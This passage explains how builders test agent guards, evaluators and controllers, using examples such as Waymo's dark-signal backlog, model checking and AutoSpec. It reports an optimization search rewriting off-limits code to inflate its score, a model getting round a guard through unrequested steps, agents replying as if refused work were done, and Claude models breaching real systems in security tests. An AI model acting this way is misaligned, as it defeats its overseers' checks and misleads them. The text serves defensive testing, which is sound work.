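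Builders can make an evaluator harder to exploit. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* (2025) resets key settings, such as which data it uses for scoring, every time it runs, so a program gains nothing by changing them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends also tracking measures that the search is not optimizing. The number of tokens kept would have been a good measure for Poudel and colleagues to track.

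To test for this failure, a builder can block a suspected shortcut and run the search again. A large drop in the score, such as the one from 95.6 to 27.0, shows that the high score depended on the shortcut. The search should then continue for a while, because it may find another way to inflate the score. Poudel and colleagues later moved the code that selects tokens into a part of the file labeled off limits. In round 1,264 of a longer run, the search rewrote that code anyway and again kept every token.

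Changing the objective can show where unwanted behavior comes from. In the shop's weekly email loop, the rule could keep a random version instead of the best seller for a few months. If false claims such as "only three left" stop spreading, selection for sales was spreading them. If the model keeps adding them to new versions, it tends to write them even without that selection. Selection and the model's own tendencies are two of the ways a whole agent can come to pursue a goal, and they need different remedies.

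Neither test can prove that no shortcut remains. People can block only the shortcuts they have thought of, and a search may need more rounds to find a shortcut than the test allows.

### When no rule fits the case

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars could also request confirmation before crossing, and so many did at once that the requests backed up. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

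A queue like this can seem to work well until it suddenly fails. Suppose a company can answer ten requests a minute and usually gets eight. If an outage raises demand to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. Its engineers had foreseen that a traffic signal might go dark, but apparently not that thousands would in one day.

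Another Fortune (2025) report says that self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure. That default would have been right in the same city in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise told regulators that its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. During the power cut, however, stopping in an intersection was part of the problem, so a single fallback rule for every unfamiliar case would have failed in one of these situations.

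A builder can look for missing rules by feeding old logs into the controller one step at a time and checking what it would do, without letting it act. Vatsa and Eiers did this for their telecom help desk, and only 5 of 17,438 turns reached a state that had not appeared in training.

A result like that is encouraging, but the number is easy to misread for three reasons:

- The logs show what happened under the old agent. A different agent takes conversations to different places. When Vatsa and Eiers gave the small Qwen model a checklist and let it reason before answering, 24 of 114 conversations reached an unseen state, compared with 2 of 965 in the main replay.
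- Vague states make coverage look better. Vatsa and Eiers also tried a simpler description that counted the remaining checks only up to three. It soon stopped producing new states, partly because 96.7% of turns fell into the "three or more" group. A controller with only one state, "customer is talking", would have perfect coverage and be useless.
- A replay takes cases one at a time. Waymo's rule covered each dark signal, so a replay of single cars could have found nothing wrong. Exposing the backlog would have required a simulation of the whole fleet asking for confirmation at once.

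### A sound rule in the wrong situation

The Cruise car's mistake was partly a perception error. An engineering review commissioned by the company found that the car had classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision, but not when a person is under the car.

Controllers that read text make similar mistakes. Vatsa and Eiers checked their text-matching rules against logs that the agent never sees. The rules correctly identified whether the customer's problem was fixed on 95.7% of turns. Conversations averaged 17 turns, so if the errors were spread evenly, about half of conversations would contain at least one. Most errors did no lasting harm, since the final controller still solved nearly all its test tasks. But most of them mistook an unfixed problem for a fixed one, which is the more dangerous mistake because it can end the conversation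 too early.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured what such errors do to a guard. A user gives the agent a project plan and then, over 44 turns, asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions others that are already finished. The agent must carry out each step once, after the steps it depends on. They compared four ways of keeping it on track:

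- The agent has only the conversation.
- It also sees an accurate checklist of what is finished, blocked or canceled.
- A separate program tracks the steps and tells the agent each turn what to do.
- The program also acts as a guard and refuses any step that is finished, blocked or canceled.

In the last two versions, a language model first works out which step the user means. It made no mistakes with the standard wording. When another model reworded every request, the first model got about 97.7% of them right, or roughly one misread request per 44-turn project.

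| What the agent gets | Projects completed correctly, standard wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Accurate checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instructions each turn | 92% | 58% |
| Instructions and a guard | 100% | 78% |

The changes in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the other two versions became much less reliable. When the program misidentified a new request as a finished step, it reported the step as already done, and the agent skipped it. The guard could not prevent this because it can only block actions, not make the agent take them. The guarded version was still the best of the four.

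A guard can also make things worse. On another benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent has to recognize from ordinary text when it is time to act. With a small model, a guard that enforced its own judgment about when to act refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. The agent did better with no guard.

Fault injection, or introducing errors on purpose, shows how much damage a wrong record can do. Zhang, Kweon and Han corrupted the guard's record of the project by switching "done" marks and deleting links between steps.

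| Average errors per project | Projects completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

By a rough calculation, four in ten of these errors ruined the project. Marking an unfinished step as done always did, so a builder has reason to double-check the record of completed steps first.

The same experiments show that a builder should check what the agent tells the user as well as what the guard blocks. With the small model, 70 of 86 refused actions came with a reply that read as if the work was done. The agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn. When the program reported the refusal to the agent immediately, none of 89 refusals came with such a reply.

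The small model also found a way around the guard. When the user asked for a blocked step, the model sometimes carried out unrequested earlier steps to unblock it. The guard allowed every call because each was valid when the model made it. A stricter guard that allowed only the step the user had requested stopped this and raised success from 88% to 96%. A useful test for guards, as well as for searches, is therefore to block one route and check whether the agent finds another.

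Fault injection cannot show how often each error will occur in use. Random errors may also imitate real ones poorly. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's main tests, the program most often missed a step because it had misunderstood the original plan, a mistake that can affect every later turn.

### Limits that exist only on paper

In round 1,264, the search rewrote code outside the pair of comments marking the part of the file it was allowed to edit. Poudel and colleagues had assumed that the search software would keep edits between these comments. But the standard prompt didn't mention the comments, and the program that applied the edits didn't check where they fell. The researchers estimate that about ten lines of code would be enough to reject edits outside the marked area.

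Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet, so nothing enforced the boundary that the testers believed was there.

The simplest check is to try to cross the boundary before the agent can. A builder can run a short script in the agent's place that tries everything the agent must not do, such as loading an outside web page, editing a locked file or placing an order above the cap. Every attempt should fail. This takes minutes, and trying to load an outside page would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. But the check covers only the routes the script tries, and the settings can change the next day,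 so it is worth repeating at the start of every run.

A boundary may also have a hole in its design. Model checking can find this by working through every situation a controller can reach and comparing each one with a written property. Suppose the shop's controller has four rules, and its guard checks both the supplier and the total:

1. If there is no order, call the solver.
2. If the order has no "checked" mark, run the guard. Add the mark if the order passes, and discard the order if it fails.
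3. If a supplier reports a shortage, buy the missing units from whoever sells them cheapest.
4. If the order has a "checked" mark, send it.

The property is that every order sent has passed the guard in its final form. Each rule looks reasonable, and ordinary tests may never include a shortage at the wrong moment. A model checker lists all the possibilities:

| Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|
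| A. No order | The solver returns one (B) |
| B. Order without a mark | The guard passes it (C) or rejects it (A), or a shortage changes it (B) |
| C. Order with a mark, unchanged since the check | The controller sends it (E), or a shortage changes it (D) |
| D. Order with a mark, changed since the check | The controller sends it (F), or another shortage changes it (D) |
| E. Sent after passing in its final form | End |
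| F. Sent without passing in its final form | End, and the property fails |

The checker then reports the path A, B, C, D, F. For instance, the guard approves an order for 60 units from supplier A and 40 from supplier B, but A then says it has only 30. The controller buys the other 30 from C, the supplier the owner excluded, and sends the order because it is still marked as approved.

Having rule 3 remove the mark fixes this. A shortage then leads from C back to B, and the controller can never reach D or F. But if the owner adds a second property, that every order eventually goes out, the checker finds that a shortage after every check would keep the controller moving between B and C forever, so the controller also needs a limit on attempts.

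This method works without predicting the solver's answer because the checker covers both a pass and a rejection at step B. The result would therefore be the same if a language model wrote the order. The method cannot show that the guard's test is correct, that the running software matches the four rules, or that the owner chose the right property. In Anthropic's case, a check of the planned design could have passed because the fault was in the configuration.

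### Rules that an optimizer writes

So far, people have written the rules and a search has worked within them. In *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a search edits the safety rules. The rules need updating because an agent's tools and prompts keep changing. Even good rules written by experts begin to block harmless work or miss new dangers if nobody updates them.

AutoSpec starts with the experts' rules and a set of recorded runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe.

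1. It applies the rules to the runs and collects the mistakes, both unsafe runs that the rules missed and safe runs that they flagged.
2. A learning program looks for properties that separate the two kinds of mistake, such as whether a file is temporary.
3. It uses these properties to generate possible edits, for example adding a condition or an exception.
4. It scores each edited set of rules on all the labeled runs and keeps the best if it beats the current one. Then it starts again.

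AutoSpec might change a rule that blocks destructive file operations into one that blocks them unless the file is temporary. On 291 runs by coding agents and agents acting in physical environments, it cut false alarms by up to 94% and still caught most unsafe runs. People can read the resulting rules, which is an advantage over a neural network that labels actions as safe or unsafe.

The risk lies in the score. It relies mainly on F1, a standard measure that combines unsafe runs caught (c), unsafe runs missed (m) and false alarms (f):

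F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f)

Suppose 20 of 100 labeled runs are unsafe, and an edit adds a broad exception.

| Rules | Unsafe runs caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.67 |
| After the edit | 19 | 1 | 2 | 0.93 |

A search that maximizes F1 accepts this edit even if the agent deleted a customer database in the missed run, because F1 counts that miss the same as one needless interruption. The agent's own search can also exploit a new exception. AutoSpec's rules check one event at a time, so an agent blocked from deleting a file in place might move it to a temporary folder and delete it there.

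People can loosen limits in the same way without any software. If the shop's owner raises the $500 cap by 5% a month because good orders keep exceeding it, the cap reaches about $898 after a year. Each increase has a sensible reason, and nobody decides to raise the cap by 80%. The pressure tends to be toward looser limits because the trouble caution causes is easy to see. When Waymo's cars stalled, the whole city noticed, and the company responded with updates meant to let them cross dark signals "more decisively". That may well be the right change, but a confirmation check that prevents a crash attracts no attention, so a company hears less about the value of such checks than about the trouble they cause.

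A builder can catch this drift by keeping a list of cases that the rules must always block and never using it for tuning. Each new version of the rules should block every case on the list. The builder should also compare it with the original as well as the latest version, because a comparison with last month's cap would never show a change of more than 5%. The list covers only the disasters that someone thought to include, and it becomes another score to optimize if people start adjusting the rules to pass it.

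### Rerunning with nothing changed

Most of these tests compare results before and after a change, but results also vary between runs of an unchanged system. As described earlier, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome on 13% of hard coding tasks. A builder who injects a fault and sees different outcomes on 10% of tasks may be seeing only ordinary variation. Running the unchanged system twice shows how much variation to expect.

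The number of tasks matters too. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a comparison detects a true difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about five points four times out of five. Many of the improvements developers report for their harnesses are too small to detect reliably with 45 tasks.

Reruns don't reveal a mistake that happens every time. If a pipeline always puts printer filament under the wrong customs heading, its reruns will all match. Reruns are also a poor way to find rare disasters. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes 300 runs without a failure to be fairly confident that fewer than 1% fail, and a 1% chance of emptying the shop's bank account would still be far too high.

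### Is an agent's behavior impossible to predict?

Some researchers doubt that any checking in advance can work. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security for agents built on language models, argue that nobody can determine beforehand whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program. The argument runs as follows:

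1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether an agent is safe.
2. Take any program and any input. Build an agent that runs the program internally and deletes all the files on its computer if the program finishes.
3. This agent is unsafe if the program finishes and safe if it doesn't.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether the program finishes. Since no method can do that for every program, the checker cannot exist.

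The proof rules out a perfect checker for all possible agents, but a builder may still be able to check a particular one. Programmers often know that a given program, such as the loop that summarizes eight web pages, will finish. The proof also assumes agents that can carry out any computation, with no limit on memory. The shop's controller can be in only six situations, so a checker can go through all of them.

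Including a language model in the agent does not change this, provided the controller limits which actions the model's answers can trigger. In the proof's example, suppose the agent runs under a controller with no command for deleting files. It is still impossible to say in general whether the internal program will finish, but the agent cannot delete files either way. The builder only has to check what the controller does with each possible answer, which is much easier than predicting the answer.

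Shi and colleagues extend their argument to guards that judge each action in context. An agent may list the files in a folder, which is harmless, and then delete them. A guard could foresee the deletion only by simulating everything the agent might do next, but it can refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it. Cases are harder when every step is acceptable and only the combination does harm. The guard then has to keep track of earlier steps, or test whether the agent could still recover afterwards, as Simplex does for vehicles.

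Checking a finite controller can establish that an agent is only able to read email, but not what it will look for. An agent with that permission can use it to summarize meeting notes or to find password-reset links. Learning what the agent will look for requires testing the model's behavior, which gives estimates rather than proofs.

A finite number of situations can still be too many to check one by one. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so 20 facts give about a million situations and 40 give about a trillion. Model checkers can avoid visiting every situation separately, but in practice an agent that keeps free-text notes and acts on them can't be checked completely. Small controllers are much easier to check. Vatsa and Eiers suggest calculating the share of states in which a policy takes an important action without a person, and a reviewer could do that by hand for the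 69 states of their telecom controller.
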